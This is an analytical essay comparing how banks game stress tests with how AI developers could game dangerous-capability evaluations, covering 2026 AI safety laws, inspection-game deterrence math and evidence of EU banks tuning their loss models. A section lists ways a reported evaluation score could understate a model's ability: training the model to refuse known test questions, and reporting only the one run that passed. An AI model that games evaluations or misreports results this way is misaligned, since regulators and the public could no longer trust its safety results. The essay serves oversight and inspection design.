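# How firms game stress tests and safety procedures, and what inspectors of AI labs should check

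## What bank stress tests, AI safety frameworks and inspections are

Regulators in many industries judge a firm's safety partly by tests that the firm helps to run and records that it keeps. Banks estimate what they would lose in a recession, carmakers measure exhaust gases in a laboratory, and companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release. This arrangement is cheap and uses the people who know the product best. But it also gives them a reason to make the product look safer than it is, since a good result can mean a larger dividend or an earlier launch. *Gaming* means improving a test result or compliance record without improving the safety it is meant to show, whether or not the firm breaks a rule.

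Bank stress tests are a good place to start because they have few steps and a fixed rule sets the money at stake based on the result.

### How a bank stress test works

A bank stress test projects a bank's losses and remaining capital in a hypothetical recession. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders. It absorbs losses before depositors do, so a bank with more capital can survive larger losses. The legal scholar Kathryn Judge describes the usual process in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*. The regulator writes one or more scenarios, which might include a jump in unemployment and steep falls in asset prices. The bank provides data on its loans and other holdings, and the regulator runs the data through a model to estimate how much capital would be left. If the projected capital is too low, the bank usually has to build it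 up by reducing dividends and share repurchases.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of loans and $12 billion of capital, a ratio of 12%. In the scenario, the model projects $7 billion of loan losses over about two years and $3 billion of income to offset them. The bank would lose $4 billion and its ratio would fall to 8%, still above the US minimum of 4.5%, so it would survive. Since 2020, the Federal Reserve has also used the projected fall to set a capital requirement for ordinary times. The bank must hold the 4.5% minimum plus a buffer equal to the fall, here 4 points, or accept limits on dividends, share repurchases and bonuses. Its requirement is therefore 8.5%, so with a ratio of 12% it can pay out $3.5 billion before the limits apply.

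Now suppose the model had projected $5 billion of loan losses instead of $7 billion. The ratio falls by only 2 points, the rule's smallest permitted buffer of 2.5 points applies, and the requirement drops to 7%. The bank can pay out $5 billion. Nothing about its loans has changed, yet shareholders can have another $1.5 billion. (These sums leave out taxes, an addition for planned dividends and a surcharge on the largest banks.)

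So it matters a good deal who produces the loss figure. In a *top-down test*, the supervisor projects losses with one model for all banks. The Federal Reserve uses this kind of test to set the buffer. In a *bottom-up test*, each bank projects its losses with its own models. The European Banking Authority's EU-wide exercise is mainly bottom-up. Banks calculate their losses under a common method, and supervisors challenge what they submit. A bank knows its borrowers better than a supervisor does, but it also has a stake in the result. Top-down testing reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the supervisor's model still runs on data that the bank supplies. US banks also run their own tests, which Judge finds useful mainly for what they reveal about the quality of a bank's risk management.

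When the first US tests were run in early 2009, Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to recapitalise any bank that failed the tests and could not raise money privately. Later tests lacked this backing. Judge considers it critical to the rigour of the 2009 tests, because regulators hesitate to publish bad news about banks when they cannot contain the consequences.

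### The same steps at an AI developer

AI developers have built a similar process. It begins with a *safety framework*, a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when a model has them. Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill now before Congress, defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks".

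For biological weapons, for example, a framework might set the danger threshold at a model that substantially helps someone with basic scientific training make a known pathogen. The developer then runs *safety evaluations*, which test for abilities and behavior relevant to serious harm. Its staff might ask the model hundreds of questions about laboratory work, or compare how far novices get on a task with and without the model's help. The results depend heavily on *elicitation*, the testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompting, tools and extra training. A model that fails when simply asked a question may succeed with a search tool and ten attempts.

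If the model reaches the threshold, or comes too close to rule it out, the framework calls for safeguards. The developer may train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, vet users, and protect its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. Senior managers then decide whether the safeguards are sufficient for release. The same question arises for *internal deployment*, the use of a model inside the company, which often starts well before public release. Around the time of release, the developer publishes a *system card*, a report on the model's testing and safeguards.

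The resemblance to a bank test weakens when one looks at who does the work.

| Step | Top-down bank test | AI developer's process |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the scenario or danger threshold | Supervisor | Developer |
| Running the test | Supervisor, on the bank's data | Developer, sometimes with outside testers whom it invites |
| Judging the result | Supervisor | Developer |
| Consequence of a bad result | Capital rules and limits on payouts | Whatever the framework prescribes; the developer can amend it |
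| Publishing the result | Supervisor | Developer, in the system card |

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models (the most capable ones) before release, and private groups such as METR and Apollo Research do similar work. These outside testers need the developer's agreement and have only the access it grants. Each developer also picks its own thresholds and tests, with no common scenario, so a pass at one company can mean something quite different from a pass at another. Even a bottom-up bank test has more outside control, because the supervisor writes the scenario and the method.

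### Evaluation, audit and inspection

People often use "evaluation", "audit" and "inspection" loosely, but the differences matter to anyone relying on the result. An *evaluation* examines a model. An *audit* independently checks a company's claims against stated criteria, usually under contract with the company. An *inspection* examines a company's records, systems and staff, and is done by someone with authority to demand access. In the biology example, the evaluator puts the laboratory questions to the model. An auditor checks the logs to see whether the developer ran every test its framework required, as it claims. An inspector can do the same, and can also demand logs that the developer would rather leave out.

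An auditor can find perfect compliance with an inadequate framework. For this reason, the drafters of the FRONTIER Act split the work between two outside parties. Under the bill, one checks whether a developer followed its framework, and for the very largest developers, another judges whether the framework and the safeguards are adequate.

Suppose a developer reports that a new model scored below its biology threshold, but the model's real ability is above it. The score could be too low for several reasons.

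- The developer trained the model to refuse the questions in a well-known test, and described this training accurately, but the model still answers when a user rewords them. That is gaming without any false statement.
- Staff ran the test five times, the model crossed the threshold in four of the runs, and the developer reported only the fifth. That is *misreporting*, which means giving a regulator, auditor or the public a false or materially incomplete account. It is the form of gaming that involves deception.
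- A fault in the scoring program counted correct answers as wrong, and nobody noticed. That is honest error.
- The testers gave the model a bare prompt and no tools because they knew no better method, and they described it openly. That is weak practice.

The score is the same in every case, so the only way to tell them apart is to look at the records behind it and what the staff knew. Weak practice becomes gaming if a developer learns that its test is too weak and keeps it because the results are convenient.

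### What developers must do, as of 6 December 2026

California and the European Union each have a binding law that already applies to the largest AI developers. New York's takes effect in January. Developers' cooperation with the US federal measures of 2026 is voluntary.

| Measure | Legal force | Who enforces it | Who may demand access |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Binding since 1 January 2026 | State attorney general | No agency has a specific right to examine models; the attorney general has general investigative powers |
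| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | State attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The office will receive reports; the law sets up no programme of inspections |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Binding since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office | The Commission, to documents and to the model itself |
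| EU code of practice | Voluntary; a way to show compliance with the Act | The AI Office monitors signatories | As under the Act |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary for developers | Nobody | Nobody; a developer may offer access |
| White House Accord of September 2026 | Voluntary | Nobody | Nobody; the auditor's contract decides |

**California.** SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The main duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. As enacted, the law requires these larger developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The duty to comply is the main novelty, because it makes a company's own promises legally binding. The company still largely chooses what goes into its framework, and it may change the framework if it publishes the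 change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that includes summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and of the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use. It must report serious safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects certain employees who report dangers. A developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages from what it publishes, but it must keep the full text for five years, which a later investigator could read.

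SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. It exempts such statements if they were reasonable and made in good faith. Civil penalties can reach $1 million per violation. The law does not require an independent audit.

**New York.** Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, which it did in March 2026. The amendments brought the text close to California's and set a starting date of 1 January 2027, so as of 6 December 2026 the Act does not yet bind anyone. Its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's, and the new office in the Department of Financial Services has its own staff for this work.

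**The European Union.** The AI Act puts mandatory duties on providers of general-purpose models. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a law-firm briefing (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), describes the penalties as significant. Providers must keep technical documentation, though the Act exempts those of free and open-source models unless the model has "systemic risk". The Act presumes systemic risk when training a model takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The amendments that the EU negotiated in 2026,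 known as the digital omnibus, mainly concern delays to the rules for high-risk systems such as hiring software.

The Act comes closest of the measures here to granting a power of inspection. The Commission can demand documents and information. If these do not settle whether a provider complies, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and their access can include source code. It can fine providers that refuse. These powers have been in force for only four months.

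The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes how providers can meet the duties. Its safety chapter commits signatories to write a framework, to send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, and to use independent outside evaluators except in certain cases. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. A provider that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show the Commission by other means that it does.

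**The executive order.** President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 covers models with advanced abilities in cyberattack and defence. According to Levi and colleagues, agencies must build a classified testing process, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of a covered model may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before wider release. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Levi and colleagues still expect some pressure to take part, since a company that stays out may be worse placed for government contracts and early access to federal security resources.

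*Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the White House insisted it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". In the same report, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary approach but objected to the NSA director's wide discretion, which he thought a government could use against a company it was quarrelling with. Outsiders could not easily check how the process worked, and on 9 September a coalition was still asking the president to publish the framework for it, in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

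On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again, though the Accord does not define who counts as independent. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. The agreement creates no regulatory requirement, and Trump described it to reporters as morally binding.

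It had no dates until the White House published some on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of that month, according to the White House wording reproduced in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing any work. A company could therefore meet every December deadline before any outsider had examined a model or a log.

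The officials who agreed on these dates belong to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, is to build a system through which developers warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). Its leaders have told companies they will not tolerate "delayed notification". But no new laws or rules were discussed at that first meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

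### Bills before Congress

The FRONTIER Act would come closest to making the Accord's outside checks compulsory. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, and it went to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The House text would require large developers to publish a framework, comply with it and hire a third party to audit their compliance every year. It defines large developers as those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also be assessed by verification organisations licensed by the Commerce Department, which could revoke their licences. In a statement, the office of Obernolte, the bill's lead sponsor, presents it as a single national standard. OpenAI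 supports parts of the bill, including the independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

Senate negotiators have discussed going further. Their draft would put a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The override could remove the California and New York duties described above. The talks had stopped by late September. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

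Senator John Kennedy has a narrower bill that would require a "kill switch" controlled by the companies themselves. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that he thought a broader AI law was unlikely even in the session after the election. In October, Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, proposed a separate plan for catastrophic risks, covered in Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. None of these proposals is law, so no federal inspector can yet demand entry to an AI lab under a statute written for that purpose.

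## How much a developer can gain by skipping or misreporting safety work

A developer that cares only about money will obey a safety law only if breaking it costs more than it brings in. The economist Gary Becker set out this comparison in a 1968 paper on crime and punishment, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offense against the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

For a firm under inspection, that chance has two parts. Let G be the firm's gain from a violation, q the chance of an inspection, d the chance that an inspection detects the violation, and F the penalty. The violation does not pay if

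q × d × F ≥ G

If inspectors examine one release in five and detect half of the violations in those they examine, a firm that commits a violation has a 10% chance of paying a fine. A $100 million fine then deters any violation worth less than $10 million to the firm.

### One week's delay against the fines in the law

Suppose a developer's safety framework requires a test that would hold up a release, and managers consider skipping it and reporting that they ran it. To put a number on the temptation, assume the following:

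- The developer earns $10 billion a quarter, or about $769 million a week.
- 5% of that revenue depends on the new release.
- The test would delay the release by exactly one week, and the lost sales never come back.
- If the developer has to pay, it pays the highest fine the law allows.
- Nothing matters to the developer except the expected sum of money.

The developer then gains about $38 million by skipping the test. SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation for missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and a developer's failure to comply with its own framework (penalty section reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15*, 2025). New York's maximums are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (New York State Senate, *Section 1427*, 2026). The EU's are far higher (European Commission, *Article 101*).

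| Law | Highest fine | Length of delay that would cost this developer the same |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 4 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 4 hours, then 13 hours |
| EU AI Act | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; here $1.2 billion | 31 weeks |

A $1 million fine can't deter this violation even if detection is certain. That conclusion does not depend much on the assumptions. Revenue overstates the gain because serving customers costs money, but if those costs took half of the $38 million in revenue, the gain would still be $19 million. The fine would be enough only if the release affected less than about 0.3% of revenue. An attorney general might get a larger total penalty by counting many violations in one episode, and the penalty section gives no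 rule for counting them, but it would take 39 violations to exceed $38 million.

Earlier versions of both state laws had higher maximum fines. SB 53's was cut from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis, and New York's were originally $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. All of these are below $38 million. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If that computing cost $500 million, a repeat offender would risk a $150 million fine, enough to deter the one-week shortcut if the chance of paying it were above 26%.

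Under the EU's ceiling, the developer with $40 billion in yearly turnover risks a $1.2 billion fine. If an inspection has an even chance of detecting the violation (d = 0.5), skipping a one-week test is unprofitable once the inspection rate q exceeds about 6%. This threshold depends heavily on the length of the test and the chance of detection. If the test would take six weeks, the gain from skipping it is $231 million and q must exceed 38%. If inspectors detect only one violation in ten, q must exceed 32% for the one-week test, and no inspection rate is high enough for the six-week test.

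The Commission may also set a fine well below the ceiling. It must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, keep the fine proportionate, and take account of commitments made under the code of practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If the fine is a tenth of the ceiling, q has to exceed 64% even for the one-week shortcut.

Article 101 applies the same maximum fine to a provider that gives the Commission misleading information in response to a request or denies it access to a model. Without that provision, a developer with something to hide could refuse an inspection and pay only a small fine.

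A developer may also be caught because an employee reports the violation. SB 53 protects employees who go to the authorities and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Suppose that inspections alone give a 3% chance of a penalty and that insiders independently give a 20% chance. The combined chance is about 22%, nearly all of it from the insiders. The expected loss is then about $270 million under the EU's maximum fine and about $220,000 under California's.

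### When a larger fine leaves violations unchanged

So far q has been fixed. In practice an inspector decides how often to inspect, and has other uses for the money. Around 1990 the political scientist George Tsebelis worked out what happens when both sides can adjust, and the result is odd.

Suppose an inspection costs the inspector c and catching a violation is worth H. If developers always complied, the inspector would stop inspecting to save money. Developers would then start violating, the inspector would resume inspections, and developers would comply again, so no fixed pair of choices is stable. In equilibrium, both sides choose at random, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing.

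A developer has nothing to gain by changing when q × d × F = G, so the inspection rate settles at G/(d × F). For the inspector, the expected value of a catch has to equal the cost of looking. If v is the share of releases with a violation, that means v × d × H = c, so

v = c/(d × H)

The violation rate does not depend on the fine. With the earlier gain of $38 million, and assuming that an inspection costs $2 million and catching a violation is worth $40 million to the inspector, the rates are as follows.

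| Case | Inspection rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of $1.2 billion, detection chance 0.5 | 6.4% | 10% |
| Same, but a fine of $2.4 billion | 3.2% | 10% |
| Same as the first case, but inspections cost $1 million | 6.4% | 5% |
| Same as the first case, but a detection chance of 0.8 | 4.0% | 6.3% |

Doubling the fine lets the inspector visit half as often, which leaves the developer as tempted as before to skip or misreport safety work. Cheaper or more accurate inspections reduce violations, which is a reason to spend on good records and skilled staff before asking a legislature for bigger fines.

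This result holds only under two conditions. First, the fine must be large enough to deter a developer who is certain to be inspected, which here means more than $77 million. California's and New York's fines are below that level, so the developer violates however often the inspector comes, and a higher maximum fine would help a lot. Second, the inspector must inspect less often when fines rise, which an agency with a fixed staff and a fixed programme of visits might not do.

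In their survey of inspection games, Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir describe a way to deter violations called inspector leadership, in which the inspector announces an inspection rate in advance and is bound to keep to it. At an announced rate of 7%, the example developer faces an expected fine of $42 million against a gain of $38 million, so violations fall from 10% to zero, at a cost of $140,000 per release. The inspector can keep the dates of the visits secret, since only the rate has to be public.

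The agency will find it hard to keep its promise to inspect at a set rate. Once developers comply, inspections find nothing, and an agency that justifies its budget by its catches will want to cut inspections. By that measure, the agency does worse with the commitment. In the game without it, the value of the agency's catches exactly equals the cost of its inspections, but with it the agency spends money and has no catches to report. The commitment therefore needs support from outside the agency, such as an inspection rate written into statute or a budget fixed for several years.

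Inspectors of frontier AI would also have far fewer targets than tax or traffic enforcers. If six companies each released four frontier models a year, inspecting all 24 at $2 million apiece would cost $48 million. A government could afford that, so q, the chance of inspection, would be 1. Deterrence would then depend on d, the chance that an inspection detects the shortcut. Against the EU's maximum fine, the one-week shortcut stops being profitable once d passes about 3%, and the six-week one once d passes 19%.

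### What the formula leaves out

A developer loses more from a week's delay when a competitor is ready to take its customers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does better by hurrying, whatever the others do, although all of them might prefer that everyone took more time. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a coordinated slowdown. Rivals that agreed to slow down would still be tempted to cheat, because a developer that cheats while the others wait also gains their customers. Such an agreement therefore needs inspection at least as much as a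 law does.

G includes only the developer's gain, and most of the possible harm would fall on other people. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, lists this mismatch between concentrated rewards and widely spread risks among its reasons for regulation. Making the developer pay for the harm helps only up to a point, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a shortcut adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million, well above the $38 million gain. But a company worth $300 billion has an expected loss of only $30 million, so the shortcut is still profitable even if courts hold the company liable for all the harm.

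Liability in court can cost a developer more than the maximum penalties in the AI statutes. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI. According to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the suit alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit also calls the company a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). SB 53's $1 million cap doesn't apply to public nuisance, which is a much older legal claim. The case is three weeks old, and nobody knows yet how much such a claim could cost an AI developer.

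When people at a company skip tests, their own gains and losses can be quite different from the company's. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a related problem, now called multitasking, in a 1991 paper. An employee divides effort between a task the employer can measure and one it can't. A bonus for the measurable task draws effort away from the other, and a larger bonus draws away more. The employer may do better to pay a flat salary or give the tasks to different people.

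An AI developer can measure launch dates and revenue more easily than careful elicitation, because a lazy test and a thorough test of a harmless model both produce a low score. A team with bonuses for launching on time can drift towards lazy tests without being told to cheat. A fine may not correct this, since the shareholders pay it. A manager with a $500,000 launch bonus at stake weighs it against the risk of losing the job, and considers a $1.2 billion fine only if the board holds the manager accountable for it. Inspectors should therefore ask how the company pays the people who run and approve its tests.

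*Reputation.* Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, suggest that a good reputation for safety helps a company attract customers and talented staff. Exposure would damage that reputation, which adds to the penalty, but reputation also adds to G. Customers and potential recruits mostly see what the company publishes, so a flattering system card earns the same goodwill as an honest one until somebody checks it. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, compares AI companies to tobacco companies, which for decades paid for research that cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. She points out that AI companies do a large share of the research on AI safety and have become more secretive about the results. She also says the comparison has limits, since some AI leaders talk openly about the risks of their products.

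*Sincere concern.* Some executives and staff would refuse to skip a test even if nobody could ever find out. With p for the overall chance of exposure, R for the loss of reputation, L for damages in court and V for the value that the decision-makers place on safety itself, a violation pays only if

G > p × (F + R + L) + V

V stands outside the brackets because it does not depend on getting caught, which makes it the most useful term where inspection is weak and the hardest for an outsider to measure. A small fine might reduce V. When Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had Israeli day-care centres fine parents for late pickups, lateness increased, apparently because parents came to treat the fine as a price. Executives might react the same way to a $1 million penalty. This is a guess, but the fine is small enough to make the worry reasonable.

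### Should inspectors assume that V is zero?

Some writers on AI policy argue that frontier labs are ordinary profit-maximising companies and that regulators should treat them as such. Training a frontier model is very expensive, and the money comes from investors and cloud-computing companies that want a return. If a lab gave up large profits for safety, the next round of funding would go to a competitor, and the lab would fall behind the frontier. The labs that remain at the frontier therefore behave as though profit came first, whatever their founders believe.

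On this view, unusual corporate structures and voluntary frameworks last only until they become expensive. The standard example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Microsoft offered to hire him and his colleagues, and he returned to the job within days.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, applied the argument to Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for slower development. Karpf pointed out that the company was winning the race, had posted two consecutive profitable quarters and was preparing to go public. He questioned whether the industry should police itself at all, even if Amodei's concern was genuine.

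Published research gives the argument some support. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, dealt with making better use of human feedback, which also makes models more helpful to paying customers. Only one paper involved building deliberately deceptive or otherwise misbehaving models to study them, and none covered the risks of many AI systems interacting. However, 24% dealt with mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to read a model's reasoning from its internal workings, which has a much less direct commercial payoff. Delaney and colleagues left the companies' values out of their analysis, partly because the effect of those values on research choices is unclear and partly because rising stakes may make the companies more profit-driven.

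The weak step, to my reading of the logic, would be the claim that investors punish restraint.

A company with a lead or healthy margins has some room to be careful, and caution can attract business. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) accepts that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a "Race to the Top" works against it. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in it. He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

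Anthropic's recent training delay is a chance to test how much a developer can gain by skipping safety work. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision and calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the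 frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

Forecasters expect the training delay to have little effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model, a figure he considers slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. In the same model, the 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, but they also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their estimate is not independent confirmation. Häggström (2026), in *Dario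 Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

These estimates concern the arrival of dangerous capabilities, and the cost to Anthropic could be much larger. At the worked example's $38 million a week, delaying a release by the full six weeks would cost $231 million, and delaying it by two or three days would cost $11 million to $16 million. Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it complicates the arguments on both sides. If restraint pleases shareholders, a pure profit maximiser might have chosen it too. Yet the profit-maximiser argument also relies on investors driving cautious companies out of the race, and here investors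 appear to have rewarded caution.

The delay is some evidence that Anthropic will accept a commercial risk for safety or for its reputation, but it does not show which mattered more. Outsiders have little evidence of why the company waited besides its own account. After an earlier temporary slowdown at Anthropic, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions.

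An inspection designer is safer assuming that V is zero. If that is wrong, a conscientious developer undergoes some unnecessary visits. But if an inspector relies on goodwill that doesn't exist, or that disappears when the chief executive changes, violations go unnoticed. Amodei himself wants the law to require every frontier company to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has.

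## How banks have gamed stress tests, and how much it mattered

Banks benefit from good stress test results, and economists can measure what banks have done to get them. European supervisors publish each tested bank's projected losses country by country, and American supervisors collect several banks' estimates of the risk on the same loan. Both sets of records suggest that banks adjust their numbers to look safer. The evidence is more mixed on whether this has let them escape the tests.

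### The 2016 European test

The most direct evidence comes from *Modeling Your Stress Away*, a 2018 paper by the Federal Reserve economists Niepmann and Stebunovs. It compares the bottom-up stress tests that the European Banking Authority (EBA) ran in 2014 and 2016.

A bank's projected loan losses can change between two tests because the scenario is harsher or milder, because the bank holds different loans (its *exposures*), or because it uses a different model to estimate losses under the scenario. A bank that wants to project lower losses without making safer loans has to change the model.

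Outsiders never see these models, so Niepmann and Stebunovs estimated them from the published projections. They fitted the equation

log(l / (1 − l)) = α + β × F

Here l is the share of its loans that a bank expects to lose in a given country and year. F measures how bad the scenario is for that country, combining GDP growth, unemployment and inflation with the same weights for every bank. α is the bank's usual level of losses, and β is its sensitivity to a bad economy. Company and household loans have separate equations for each year, all estimated on the same 50 banks. The equations explain between 58% and 70% of the variation in the projections, so they are decent but imperfect approximations of the banks' models.

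With imitation models for both years, one can ask what the 2014 models would have projected in 2016, and the reverse. These are the total loan losses in the adverse scenario:

| | 2014 scenario and loans | 2016 scenario and loans |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 models | €254 billion | €237 billion |
| 2016 models | €387 billion | €179 billion |

Losses fell by €75 billion between the two tests, from €254 billion to €179 billion. Changing one input at a time shows how much each contributed to the drop. Replacing the 2014 loans with the 2016 loans lowers the total to €237 billion, and then replacing the scenario leaves it almost unchanged. Replacing the models removes the last €58 billion, more than three quarters of the drop.

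The order matters, though. If the models change first, losses jump to €387 billion, because the 2016 models react very strongly to the 2014 scenario. So the 2016 models were not simply more lenient. Each year's models gave lower losses than the other year's on the test for which the banks actually used them, which is what one would expect if banks tuned their models to the scenario in front of them. (An inspector of AI evaluations could make a similar comparison by running last year's test method on this year's model.)

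A shorter account, *How EU banks modelled their stress away in the 2016 EBA stress tests* (Niepmann and Stebunovs, 2018), reports that total losses in 2016 would have been about 28% higher with the 2014 models. The euro figures in the table give 33%. The 28% is the same gap measured in logarithms.

A few banks account for much of the effect. On average, the model changes saved a bank 2.8% of its core capital, or 1.7% after adjusting for changes in the riskiness of its loans. For the ten banks with the largest effect, the average saving was 15%. For the bank in the earlier example, which has $12 billion of capital, saving 1.7% is worth $0.2 billion, which hardly matters, but saving 15% is worth $1.8 billion, nearly half of its projected $4 billion loss.

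The pattern across banks is more suspicious than the total. The banks that the new scenario would have hurt most also benefited most from changes to their models. If the new scenario would have raised a bank's losses by 10%, its model changes typically lowered them by about 14%. Changes in the riskiness of its loans do not explain this. The link was also stronger for countries where a bank had a larger share of its loans, and adjustments there have a larger effect on the bank's total losses.

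Some of this pattern could be a statistical artefact. Both quantities depend on an estimate of the loss that a 2014 model would predict in the 2016 scenario. If that estimate is too high, it overstates both how hard the scenario hit the bank and how much the bank gained from changing its model. But Niepmann and Stebunovs report very similar results when they measure the model changes on the 2014 scenario and loans, so that only one of the quantities depends on the estimate. The artefact is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

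### How investors reacted

European supervisors consider stress-test results when setting capital requirements, so investors had a reason to react to them. Niepmann and Stebunovs examined share prices on 1 and 2 August 2016, the first two trading days after the results came out. Among 32 listed banks, a 10% reduction in projected losses due to model changes was associated with a share-price gain of about 0.2 percentage points, after accounting for general market movements.

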